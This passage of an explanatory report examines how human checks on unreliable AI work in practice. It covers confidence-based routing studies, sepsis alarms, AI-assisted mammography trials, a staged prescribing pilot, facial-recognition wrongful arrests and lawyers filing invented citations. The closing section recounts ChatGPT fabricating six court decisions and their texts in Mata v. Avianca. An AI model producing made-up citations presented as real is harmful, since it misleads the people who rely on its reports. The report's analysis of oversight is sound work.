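| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with the estimate | 74.9% |

In the fifth policy tested, people decided every case using a coarser signal with only three possible values. This worked as well as showing them the full estimate. Once the AI was deciding the cases it was confident about, showing people the estimate for the rest made no clear difference, as one might expect, since an estimate near 50% gives them very little information. Nearly all the benefit came from choosing which cases the AI decided and which went to people.

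Routing raised accuracy by 1.6 points over the AI alone and took an average of 20 seconds of human time per statement, or about 21 minutes for each additional right answer. The equivalent figure at DeepMind was about two hours, although the tasks were different.

### Why the results differ

The DeepMind experiment offers a third comparison. For Agarwal and colleagues, the low-confidence columns show the case where the AI's estimate was exactly 50%.

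| | AI, all cases | People, all cases | AI, low confidence | People, low confidence | Gain from routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 87.7% | 80.6% | 60.5% | 71.3% | 1.6 points |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 73.3% | 68.9% | 50% | 62% | 1.6 points |
| Xu and colleagues | 68.9% | 49.9% | 37.7% | 35.2% | 0.4 points |

In all three studies, people were less accurate than the AI overall. Routing clearly helped only where people did better than the AI on the cases in which it had low confidence. Whether they do depends partly on the task. Anyone who can look up a statement has an advantage over an AI that can only guess whether it is true, but a member of the public is unlikely to do better on an organic chemistry problem that the AI finds difficult. Xu and colleagues point out that experts might have produced a very different result.

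The triggers also differed in quality. Agarwal and colleagues calibrated one kind of estimate on tens of thousands of similar statements, while Xu and colleagues used 634 items to set thresholds for eight very different test sets.

The gain may also shrink as AI improves. In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues calculated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model from that summer. The share of statements that should go to people falls from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the predicted gain over full automation falls from 2.3 points to 0.4. The researchers ran no new experiment, so the calculation assumes that people would respond to the new model's estimates as they did to the old one's. They checked 20 of the new model's apparent mistakes and found that in 12 the official answer was wrong or ambiguous, so people may have even less to correct than the calculation suggests.

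### Reviewers with too many hard cases

A threshold chosen without accounting for staff capacity may send people more cases than they can handle. Suppose a trigger flags 200 cases a day, the AI got 60 of them wrong, and staff have time to review 100 properly. If they rush through all 200 and get a fifth of them wrong, they correct 48 mistakes but spoil 28 right answers, a net gain of 20. If they review only the 100 with the lowest confidence, 45 of which are mistakes, and get 5% wrong, they correct about 43 and spoil about 3. The net gain doubles to 40, even though 15 flagged mistakes go unreviewed.

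The right threshold therefore depends on how many people are at work, and it may need to change during the day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) uses a deferral rule that accounts for how many cases a person has already handled. The tired people in its tests were simulated, so hospitals would still have to measure how quickly their own staff tire.

Escalated cases are also harder for people, so an organisation whose staff are right 80% of the time overall may find them less accurate on those cases. DeepMind's raters were about 9 percentage points less accurate on low-confidence cases than on all cases, and Xu and colleagues' participants were about 15 points less accurate. CoDoC allows for this by estimating how well clinicians do at each AI score. Agarwal and colleagues found that statements GPT-4o was unsure about were only slightly harder for people.

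A trigger can also send reviewers an unusual mix of cases. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three deferral methods on the task of detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. When set to send 10% of all X-rays to people, the methods sent 38–48% of those in the rarer class, which made up about 3% of the training images. Reviewers therefore see a very different mix of patients from the one they know, though this may be what a hospital wants.

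The researchers then asked 226 people to sort 150 images of galaxies into two types. People who saw mostly one type were less accurate on that type than people who saw a more even mixture. One might have expected lower accuracy on the rare type instead. Pesenti and colleagues think that participants expected a more even split and began to doubt themselves after a long run of the same answer, as students do when every answer on a test seems to be B. This explanation came from an exploratory analysis. Telling reviewers what mixture to expect might solve the problem, but the study still conflicts with an assumption behind most deferral methods, that people's accuracy doesn't depend on which other cases they receive.

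### When the data change

An escalation rule can stop working when the patients, equipment or questions change. Dvijotham and colleagues tested their mammography AI, trained on British and American images, on patients from an American screening centre that was new to it. Its accuracy dropped. They then retuned the escalation rule, but not the AI, using 8,783 local cases, including 139 cancers. The retuned process could either detect 6.9 percentage points more cancers than the centre's own readers without a meaningful rise in false alarms, or raise fewer false alarms without detecting meaningfully fewer cancers. It also needed less than half as many human readings.

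This is encouraging, but the hospital has to know that something has changed and have local cases with confirmed diagnoses. An AI may remain confident on unfamiliar cases, and then the number of escalations stays the same while more mistakes get through. Staff who look only at escalated cases would never see those mistakes. People can look for them by checking a random sample of the answers that were not escalated. If 1% of these are wrong, a sample of 300 will contain about three mistakes, so a small deterioration can take a while to notice.

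### Many marked errors or a few unmarked ones

An organisation choosing between two AI systems might prefer the one that makes fewer mistakes. In the earlier escalation example, the AI was wrong on 30% of cases, but its trigger caught 95% of those mistakes. People reviewed 56.5% of the cases, and 3.8% of the final answers were wrong.

Suppose a second AI is wrong on only 10% of cases, but its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. The same reviewers check the same number of cases, but now have to pick them at random. The final error rate is 6.2%, because the reviewers see fewer than two fifths of the second AI's mistakes. To match the first process, the second AI would have to be wrong on fewer than 5% of cases. An AI whose confidence helps reviewers find its mistakes can therefore be the safer choice, even if it makes three times as many mistakes as the alternative.

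This holds only if there are enough people to act on the warnings. If they can review just 10% of the cases, the first AI's process will be wrong at least 20.5% of the time, even if every case they review is one of its mistakes. The rival's process will be wrong 9.3% of the time. An organisation with few reviewers should probably buy the more accurate AI, and one with many should first find out how well each system flags its own mistakes.

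## Clinical trials and hospital deployments

Two studies of the same sepsis alarm, both using patients from 2019, come closest to testing the claim on real patients. Researchers in Michigan found that the alarm was bad at predicting sepsis. A randomised trial at a hospital in Cleveland found that patients did better when staff could see the alarm's alerts.

### One sepsis model, two verdicts

The Epic Sepsis Model comes with the medical-record software that Epic Systems sells to hospitals. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked its scores for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed 67% of those who developed sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from chance. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction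 tool less accurate than claimed* reports that an alerted patient had a 12% chance of having sepsis, so staff would have to evaluate eight patients to find one case. The model also added little to what clinicians already knew, since only 7% of patients with sepsis were both flagged by the model and not treated in time by clinicians.

The Cleveland trial took place in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a public hospital system, between August and December 2019. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) describes 598 patients, all of whom set off the alarm. The last digit of each patient's internal ID number determined whether staff were notified. For 285 patients, a flag appeared on the department's electronic patient board and a pharmacist received a notification. For the other 313, the computer only recorded the alert.

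Tarabichi (2021), in *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration*, gives the fuller results:

| | Alert hidden | Alert shown | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time from arrival to antibiotics | 3.0 hours | 2.3 hours | 0.039 |
| Median days alive and out of hospital, out of 28 | 22.5 | 24.1 | 0.011 |
| Died within 28 days | 9.9% | 6.0% | 0.077 |
| Came back to the hospital within 28 days | 30.7% | 24.6% | 0.096 |

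The alert could change which patients staff looked at first, but it could not order a drug. About seven in ten patients received antibiotics whether or not staff saw the alert, so showing it did not lead to more treatment. A protocol that limits an AI's influence should have this result. False alarms took some of the staff's attention, but they don't seem to have put extra people on antibiotics.

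### Was it the same model?

Both studies almost certainly used the first version of Epic's sepsis model, because Epic released it in 2018 and did not release the second until 2022 (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the first version as a regression with static coefficients, which means the formula did not adapt to each hospital.

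However, MetroHealth ran the model only in the emergency department, with a threshold of 5, while the Michigan study used a threshold of 6 and covered patients throughout the hospital. Before the trial, MetroHealth also ran the model silently for nine months. Tarabichi reports that it caught 89.5% of the patients it was meant to identify, compared with 33% in Michigan.

Part of this gap comes from which patients each study counted. MetroHealth counted people with a suspected infection who died or spent at least three days in intensive care, while Michigan used surveillance criteria and diagnostic codes. The timing of the scores also matters. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the Michigan study, suggests in Relias Media's *Two Similar Studies, Two Different Conclusions* that MetroHealth's check included scores recorded after patients had developed sepsis. The score rises when a clinician prescribes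 antibiotics, so a late score can look very accurate.

University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports how often the sepsis model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it, in a study of 77,000 hospitalised adults. The figure was 87% using all the model's scores, 62% using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% using only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have relied heavily on signs that a clinician was already worried.

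Timing also matters in the two county emergency departments mentioned earlier. According to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, the share of correct alerts there rises from 7.6% to 31.4% if an alert counts as correct when the patient had sepsis at any point in the hospital visit, even before the alert.

Most alerts were false by any of these measures. Even in MetroHealth's own favourable check, 73% were. The model was unreliable in the sense that matters here, because a hospital that treated every alert as a diagnosis would usually have been wrong.

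### Why showing the alert may have helped

An alarm that mostly flags cases clinicians already suspect may still help by alerting other staff. A physician may suspect sepsis while the pharmacist who has to prepare the drug knows nothing about it.

Some of the trial's results support this. The median time between a physician's order for antibiotics and the patient receiving them fell from 0.7 hours to 0.4. The physician had already decided to treat by then, so this part of the gain probably came from telling the pharmacist. The prediction itself may have helped too, since the time from alert to order fell from 1.4 hours to 0.6, and the time from arrival to antibiotics fell from 3.6 hours to 2.7 among the 341 patients for whom the score came first.

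The trial cannot separate these effects because it had only two groups. A third group, in which the pharmacist was notified because of a nurse's suspicion or a simple checklist score, would have shown whether the hospital needed the model. In the trial, showing this alert to these people worked better than hiding it. MetroHealth had also standardised its sepsis response and trained its staff beforehand, but it did so for everyone, so those changes don't explain the difference between the groups.

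The benefit may also be exaggerated, because the same staff treated both groups and may have reached flagged patients sooner partly by making others wait. Only 48 patients died within 28 days, so the difference in deaths between the groups could be due to chance. An extra day and a half out of hospital also seems a lot to gain from getting antibiotics 42 minutes earlier, and the correlation between time to antibiotics and days out of hospital was weak (−0.18).

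The trial included only patients who set off the alarm, so it also gives no information about those the model missed. These patients received the same care as before if staff did not know or care that the alarm was silent, but some may have received worse care if staff took the silence as reassurance, and the trial's results would not show it.

Singh had helped show how poor the model was, but he accepted the main finding. He told Relias Media that a model with modest performance can still speed up treatment when a hospital links it to an intervention. He pointed out that the intervention was limited to the emergency department, with one alert per patient, and that the pharmacist was free to decide how to respond.

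### Later evidence on sepsis alarms

Few researchers have measured what happens to patients. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies of machine-learning alarms and found that only three measured anything beyond predictive accuracy. In one of these, a cluster-randomised trial in Thailand, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival when the alarm was used, compared with about 60% without it.

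The alarm that labels unfamiliar patients "indeterminate" and sends its alerts to nurses also seems to have worked well. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* reports that the in-hospital death rate among sepsis patients fell by 1.9 percentage points after its introduction. This was a before-and-after comparison, and the death rate from sepsis tends to fall over time anyway, partly because hospitals diagnose more mild cases.

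Claims for Epic's newer alarm need the same care. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* compares a hospital system before and after it began showing clinicians the alarm's output in August 2024. Afterwards, 1.21% of inpatients died, while a statistical model predicted that 1.82% would have died without the alarm. The difference is a third of predicted deaths from all causes. Sepsis accounts for about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, so to explain the difference, the alarm would have had to prevent nearly every death from sepsis. A change in something else, such as the mix of patients, is a much more likely explanation.

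The second version of the model is clearly better than the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The new version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. But when they set the new version to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13–26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours.

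The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also varied from 14 to 37 across the four systems, on a scale of 0 to 100. A hospital that copied MetroHealth's procedure and threshold could therefore end up with a very different process.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The largest trial, MASAI, tested a much better AI. Between April 2021 and December 2022, 105,934 Swedish women had mammograms, and a computer randomly assigned each examination to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

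In the trial reported in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), radiologists could always see the AI's score. For scores of 8 and above, they read the mammogram first without help and then with the AI's marks on suspicious areas. The AI could therefore remove a second reader and draw attention to a spot, but only a radiologist could recall a woman for more tests or clear her. Radiologists could also refer a difficult case to a meeting of two colleagues.

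The main results come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) and *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). Interval cancers are those found between screenings.

| | Two radiologists | AI with one or two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
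| Interval cancers | 93 | 82 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled | 1,027 | 1,110 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |

The radiologists did 44% less reading and found more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. Lång and colleagues suggest that a radiologist reads about 50 examinations an hour. At that speed the procedure would have saved around 970 hours, although nobody measured the actual time.

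The headline on Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* slightly overstates the result by claiming fewer missed cancers. The difference between 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it could easily be due to chance. The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20% and narrowly succeeded, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

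The higher sensitivity may partly reflect cancers that would never have caused any trouble. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers probably would not have surfaced within two years, though some may have been dangerous ones caught very early. Of the 76, 53 were invasive and 23 were *in situ*, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Later screening rounds should show how many were worth finding.

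### What the radiologists added

In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, the AI gave a score of 10 to 7% of the examinations in the AI group, and these contained 208 of the 244 cancers. The radiologists found another 30 cancers among examinations scored 8 or 9, with about 212 readings per cancer. They found the remaining six among those scored 1 to 7, with roughly 5,000 readings, or about 100 hours of work, per cancer.

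This result makes it harder to decide how much checking to pay for. A programme that stopped reading the lowest-scoring mammograms would avoid three quarters of the first readings and miss very few of the cancers it now finds, but those six women would have received an all-clear that nobody had checked.

The radiologists also overruled the AI on about three in five of the examinations it rated as highest risk. It marked 490 examinations as extra high risk, and radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 189, of whom 136 had cancer.

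Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists a score before they decided, even though wrong suggestions often misled radiologists in the mammogram experiment. They expected a high score to make radiologists more careful about missing something, and a low score to make them less likely to raise a false alarm. They concluded from the unchanged false-positive rate that the scores had done no harm, but that rate doesn't measure the cancers radiologists miss when they relax over low scores. Interval cancers are better evidence, and there were no more of them in the AI group. Lång and colleagues still warn that over-reliance could grow once radiologists get used to a system they believe is safe.

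### Transpara on its own

MASAI is strong evidence for its protocol but does little to support the claim about unreliable AI, because Transpara performs well alone. In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* (2023), Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues ran the same version on 257,671 old mammograms from Denmark. When they set its specificity to match the first radiologist's, 97.8%, it caught 58.6% of the cancers and the radiologist caught 63.7%. Two radiologists, with a third to settle disagreements, caught 73.9%.

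So Transpara was a little worse than one radiologist and clearly worse than the standard procedure. The radiologist did only slightly better, and nobody would call the radiologist unreliable. Screening is meant to narrow down who needs a closer look, so false alarms are expected. In the interim analysis, screening found no cancer in 93% of the women to whom Transpara gave a score of 10, but most of the women whom radiologists recall don't have cancer either.

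The trial also never compared the AI procedure with a single radiologist working without AI. Dropping the second reader would by itself have produced some of the saving, and the trial does not show how many more cancers would have been missed as a result. Jessie Gommers, the trial's first author, told The ASCO Post that the results do not support replacing health-care professionals with AI, because at least one radiologist still reads every mammogram.

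### AI as an extra reader

Other screening programmes keep both radiologists and use the AI only to add cases for review, as in the invented screening example earlier. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection of breast cancer* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes such a service in Hungary. If both radiologists cleared a woman but the AI flagged her, another radiologist reviewed the mammogram and decided whether to recall her. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) puts the resulting increase in cancers found at 7%.

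Lehnen and colleagues tried a similar arrangement on 15,356 women in Germany, using nearly the same version of Transpara as MASAI. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's output. Any case that either of them or the AI considered suspicious went to a meeting of three radiologists, so the AI could add cases to the agenda but not remove them. At the meeting, the radiologists also saw the AI's output and decided what to do.

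| | Two radiologists | With the AI as third reader |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 105 | 115 |
| Cases discussed at the meeting | 1,403 | 2,264 |
| Women recalled | 689 | 838 |

Finding each additional cancer took about 86 more discussions and 14 needless recalls. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the kind of cancers found. Nine of the ten were invasive, and all nine were of a type that usually grows slowly, so finding them a little earlier may matter less than you would expect from their number alone.

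The AI missed 13 cancers that the radiologists found. Four of these were triple-negative, an aggressive type that is harder to treat. The AI could only add cases, so its misses had no effect. If the clinic had let it clear women, some of those misses would have harmed women with this aggressive type.

The real gain may be smaller than ten cancers, because the radiologists may have read less carefully knowing that the AI would check after them. Lehnen and colleagues could not test this because they had no separate group of women whose scans were read without AI.

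### A safety net in Germany

Germany's PRAIM study tested something between these two arrangements. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 463,094 women screened at 12 sites. Two radiologists still read every mammogram. The AI labelled some examinations as clearly normal. If a radiologist was about to clear a woman whose mammogram the AI had rated highly suspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted a second look. The radiologist could accept or dismiss the alert.

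This safety net issued an alert in 3,959 of about 261,000 examinations. Radiologists accepted the alert in 1,077 cases, roughly a quarter, which led to 204 diagnoses of breast cancer. The detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, and the recall rate was no higher with the AI.

Screening might have found some of the 204 cancers anyway, because the other radiologist could have spotted them. The comparison between the groups is also weaker than MASAI's, because radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each examination rather than having it assigned at random. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this, but they could only account for recorded differences.

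The safety-net alert is well timed because it appears after the radiologist has formed an opinion, so it can't influence the first reading. But a radiologist who sees the "normal" label first may give the mammogram less attention, so an AI that wrongly labelled cancers as normal could do harm. The safety net would not help in those cases, because the alert appears only when the AI has marked a mammogram as suspicious.

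### Coloured alerts in Kenyan clinics

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study by Penda Health and OpenAI, describes AI Consult, a tool used in Penda's Nairobi clinics. Screening tools and sepsis alarms produce a single score, whereas AI Consult uses a language model to comment on a whole consultation. It reads the record as the clinician writes it and returns a colour. Green means it found no problem. Yellow offers advice that the clinician may ignore. Red marks a possible danger, and the clinician has to look at the comment before continuing but can then reject it.

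The protocol therefore directs more of a clinician's attention to more serious suspected mistakes. The AI can't change a diagnosis or a prescription, but it may still do harm if a clinician follows its bad advice or takes a green signal as proof that nothing is wrong.

The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with AI Consult. Of the patients whose clinicians had the tool, 3.8% said they were not feeling better afterwards, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people who visit a primary-care clinic get better anyway, so detecting a modest benefit would take a much larger study.

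At first, about 35–40% of visits ended with a red alert still unresolved, whether or not clinicians could see the alerts. Penda then appointed colleagues to promote the tool, tracked how people used it and encouraged them to respond to its alerts. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. The software was already running before these efforts, but clinicians were largely ignoring it, so much of the improvement seems to have come from the clinics' work to get it used.

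### A protocol that loosens in stages

All these arrangements fix the amount of human control in advance. In October 2026, Utah started a pilot in which human control decreases as the AI treats more patients (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). The AI, from Nolla Health, can prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of topical drugs. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

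The pilot is too new to count as evidence that the design works. The design is appealing because it puts the most checking where people know least about the AI. The short list of drugs also limits the harm from a mistake and, unlike the physicians' checks, applies to every patient.

The number of patients at each stage limits how much anyone can learn from it. If the physician finds no serious error in the first 100 patients, we can be 95% confident only that the AI's serious error rate is below about 3%. After 500 patients without one, the limit is about 0.6%. That may be acceptable for acne cream, but a drug that can kill would need much longer stages.

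In the second stage, physicians review prescriptions afterwards instead of approving them first, so they can only correct a bad one, perhaps after the patient has started using the drug. The first stage may also make the AI look better than it is, because the physician sees the AI's choice before approving it, and some mistakes may go unnoticed and count as successes. Having a second physician prescribe independently for some of the 100 patients would give a better estimate of the AI's error rate.

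### Separating the protocol from the AI

These studies measured error rates and workloads in ordinary practice, which the laboratory experiments could not do. In MASAI, 16 radiologists read tens of thousands of mammograms over many months. Nearly all the mammograms were normal, and nobody planted mistakes for the radiologists to find. The radiologists also actually did fewer readings, whereas researchers calculated CoDoC's reduction from old records.

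Hospitals introduce an AI and a protocol together, so a trial usually measures their combined effect. MetroHealth's patients did better with an alert and a pharmacist. MASAI combined AI risk scores, marks on the mammograms and a rule about when to use a second reader. Neither trial shows what would happen if another hospital kept the AI but dropped the pharmacist, or kept the rule but used a worse AI.

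A trial could separate the effect of the AI from that of the protocol by keeping the AI the same and randomising the protocol, for example by sending every alert to the physician but only half of them to the pharmacist too. Or it could keep the protocol and change the AI. Four health systems made this second kind of change, without planning it as a trial, when they replaced the first version of Epic's sepsis model with the second. According to Wong, Currey and colleagues, they did not change how staff handled the alerts. The new version was much more accurate at every site, but Wong and colleagues did not study whether fewer patients died. If careful research found that deaths hardly changed, that would suggest that the quality of the AI matters less than what the staff do with it, or that neither version was much use.

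## Case reports from policing, courts and public offices

Trials like those in Cleveland and Sweden are rare outside medicine. Police departments, courts and government agencies also require people to check what an AI produces, but most of the evidence about these requirements comes from lawsuits, judges' orders and administrative records. Such sources can show exactly where a check failed, though they are much less useful for estimating how often checks fail.

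### Facial recognition as a source of leads

To identify a stranger in surveillance footage, police put a picture of the face into software that compares it with a database of photographs. The software returns the most similar faces, each with a similarity score. At most one person on the list can be the person in the footage, and if that person isn't in the database, every name on the list is wrong.

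James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, estimated that facial recognition technology would misidentify people 96% of the time if officers used it by itself. The estimate appears in the *First Amended Complaint* (2023) that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights organisation, filed for Robert Williams in his wrongful-arrest suit.

Even if only one facial recognition lead in 25 is right, the tool will help solve crimes without putting innocent people in jail if officers can easily rule out the other 24. Many police departments therefore tell officers to treat a match only as a lead. Under the written policy in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, matches are "strictly investigative leads" and officers must make their own identification.

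Police have still arrested the wrong people, and ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) counts 15 publicly known cases in the United States. The complaint is part of a lawsuit by Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, against Jacksonville Beach and others. The account below is Dillon's side of the case, not a court's findings, though it quotes the investigator's notes and the warrant.

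### How a lead became an arrest

1. In November 2023, a man in a Jacksonville Beach McDonald's tried to get a girl under 12 to leave with him. An officer used a phone to photograph the surveillance footage on a computer screen. The man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera.
2. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the pictures through facial recognition and reported a "93% match" with Dillon. The sergeant apparently gave no warning about the quality of the pictures and did not mention any other candidates.
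3. The investigator phoned Dillon, who said that he lived in Fort Myers, had never been to Jacksonville Beach, and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. The investigator did not record the call in the file.
4. An officer showed the restaurant's manager six photographs, including Dillon's. She said she was 100% sure that Dillon was the man. Nobody showed the photographs to the girl.
5. A search of the county's number-plate readers found no trace of Dillon's two vehicles around the date of the crime.
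6. After six months without further work on the case, the investigator applied for a warrant, citing the 93% match and the manager's choice. The application left out the phone call, the number-plate search, and the fact that Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. A judge signed it, and police arrested Dillon in August 2024. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

The "93%" was misleading because a similarity score is the software's measure of how alike two images are, not the probability that they show the same person. The Florida database held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. If one in a million looked enough like the man in the blurred picture to fool a witness, the database would contain about 38 such images, and the software is designed to find them.

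The photo line-up depended on the software's match, so it was not an independent check. The software had selected Dillon because he resembled the culprit, and police then chose the other five photographs because they resembled Dillon. Dillon was therefore likely to look more like the culprit than anyone else in the line-up, even though he was innocent.

A witness's choice from a line-up can be much weaker evidence if software found the suspect by appearance. As an invented example, suppose half the suspects in line-ups are guilty, and witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time. If police found the suspects through something unrelated to appearance, such as a car's number plate, witnesses might pick an innocent one 5% of the time. A witness's choice would then raise the probability of guilt from 50% to 92%. If software found the suspects by their looks, witnesses might pick an innocent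 one 40% of the time, and the same choice would raise the probability only to 60%.

The investigator had some reason to trust the manager, who knew the man as a regular customer. But that was also the best evidence against the match, since someone who lives 300 miles away is unlikely to be a regular. The warrant application did not mention this evidence. The judge, the last person who could have stopped the arrest, therefore had to rely on an incomplete account, much like a doctor who reads an AI's summary without seeing the scan.

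In Williams's case, the second check could add even less information. A thief stole watches from a Detroit shop in October 2018, and the software matched a dim image of the thief to Williams's expired driving licence. It did not return his current licence photograph, an omission that might have made someone suspicious. A detective then arranged a photo line-up for a security consultant who had not been in the shop that day and had only watched the video the image came from. She compared the line-up photographs with a still from that video. Police arrested Williams in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours.

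### Changing the rule

According to the ACLU, Detroit had no policy on facial recognition when its officers investigated Williams. The department told Michigan Public, in *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), that it had since created one with three independent sign-offs. In February 2023, however, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for robbery and carjacking after using facial recognition and then a photo line-up. Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues* reports that the police chief said the software had done what it was designed to do, and that the department blamed the line-up. The department's explanation has some merit, but three sign-offs on a match do not make a later line-up independent of that match.

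Under the 2024 settlement of Williams's suit, as the ACLU of Michigan describes it, Detroit police may not arrest anyone based only on a facial recognition match, or only on a match followed by a line-up. They may hold a line-up after a match only if independent and reliable evidence already links the suspect to the crime. The settlement also requires an audit of every case since 2017 in which police used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant, and a federal court can enforce the terms for four years.

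This provision is much more useful than telling officers that a match is only a lead, because it specifies what does not count as corroboration. The Jacksonville Beach policy had no such provision, set no standard for image quality, and did not require a supervisor to review the evidence before an officer applied for a warrant.

Some officers ignored even the basic rule that a match needs corroboration. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* quotes a complaint in which an officer admits that an arrest based on facial recognition required corroboration and that there was none. A Louisiana sheriff's office obtained a warrant for Randal Reid, a Georgia man who had never been to Louisiana. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* describes a later memo in which a senior officer reminded commanders that matches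 were only for generating leads. Reid received a $200,000 settlement.

A police rule can also fail because the match comes from outside the police. In a letter about Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman whom police arrested at the request of Maryland officers, the ACLU (2026) quotes a memo from a bank's fraud investigator to a detective. Facial recognition had suggested Williams in response to a crime alert. The investigator compared her arrest photographs with surveillance stills and told the detective that this had led to her identification. The lead could therefore have looked like a person's judgment when it reached the police. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* reports that police then confirmed it only by having an officer compare the pictures.

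Wrongful arrests have continued. In July 2025, US marshals arrested Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, at gunpoint for a crime in Fargo, North Dakota. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that she is suing the city and a detective for $10 million. Jalil Richardson, from North Carolina, spent nearly three months in jail in an investigation by the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, which had also supplied Dillon's match. Prosecutors dropped the charges against him in May 2026.

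### What judges have required

American courts have not settled how much corroboration a facial recognition match needs. Woodruff sued the officer who prepared her arrest warrant. The judge called her arrest and time in jail troubling but dismissed the suit because her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, the reasonable grounds that an arrest requires. Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025) adds that the officer was not immediately aware of evidence that would have ruled Woodruff out.

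In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky allowed a similar suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio to continue. He had gone to jail over a bad cheque, and prosecutors dropped the case after he showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented it. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the detective denies wrongdoing and that the court has not yet decided whether he is liable.

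Osorio's complaint alleges that the detective relied on the match alone, whereas the officers in Woodruff's case also had a line-up. If courts accept a line-up built around the match as corroboration, a ban on *uncorroborated* matches may do little for people like Dillon. The Kentucky judge also saw good reason to think that nobody would have issued the warrant if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio, and this point could help people like Dillon more.

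### Invented citations

A lawyer can check whether a court case exists in a minute or two using a legal database, whereas it is hard to check a photograph against a stranger's face. American lawyers also have a clear duty to check their cases. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in law.

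Some lawyers have filed AI-generated citations without checking them. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, a lawyer used ChatGPT for research and put six non-existent decisions into a brief. A colleague signed it without looking them up. When the airline's lawyers could not find the cases, the two lawyers submitted texts of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers remain responsible for the accuracy of what they file.

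People may skip such an easy check partly because each one seems pointless. Suppose an AI invents one citation in 100, and looking up a citation takes two minutes. A lawyer would spend more than three hours, on average, to find each fake. But about one in four briefs with 30 citations would contain at least one. Invented citations also look real, with plausible parties, courts and dates, so nothing prompts a busy lawyer to check them.

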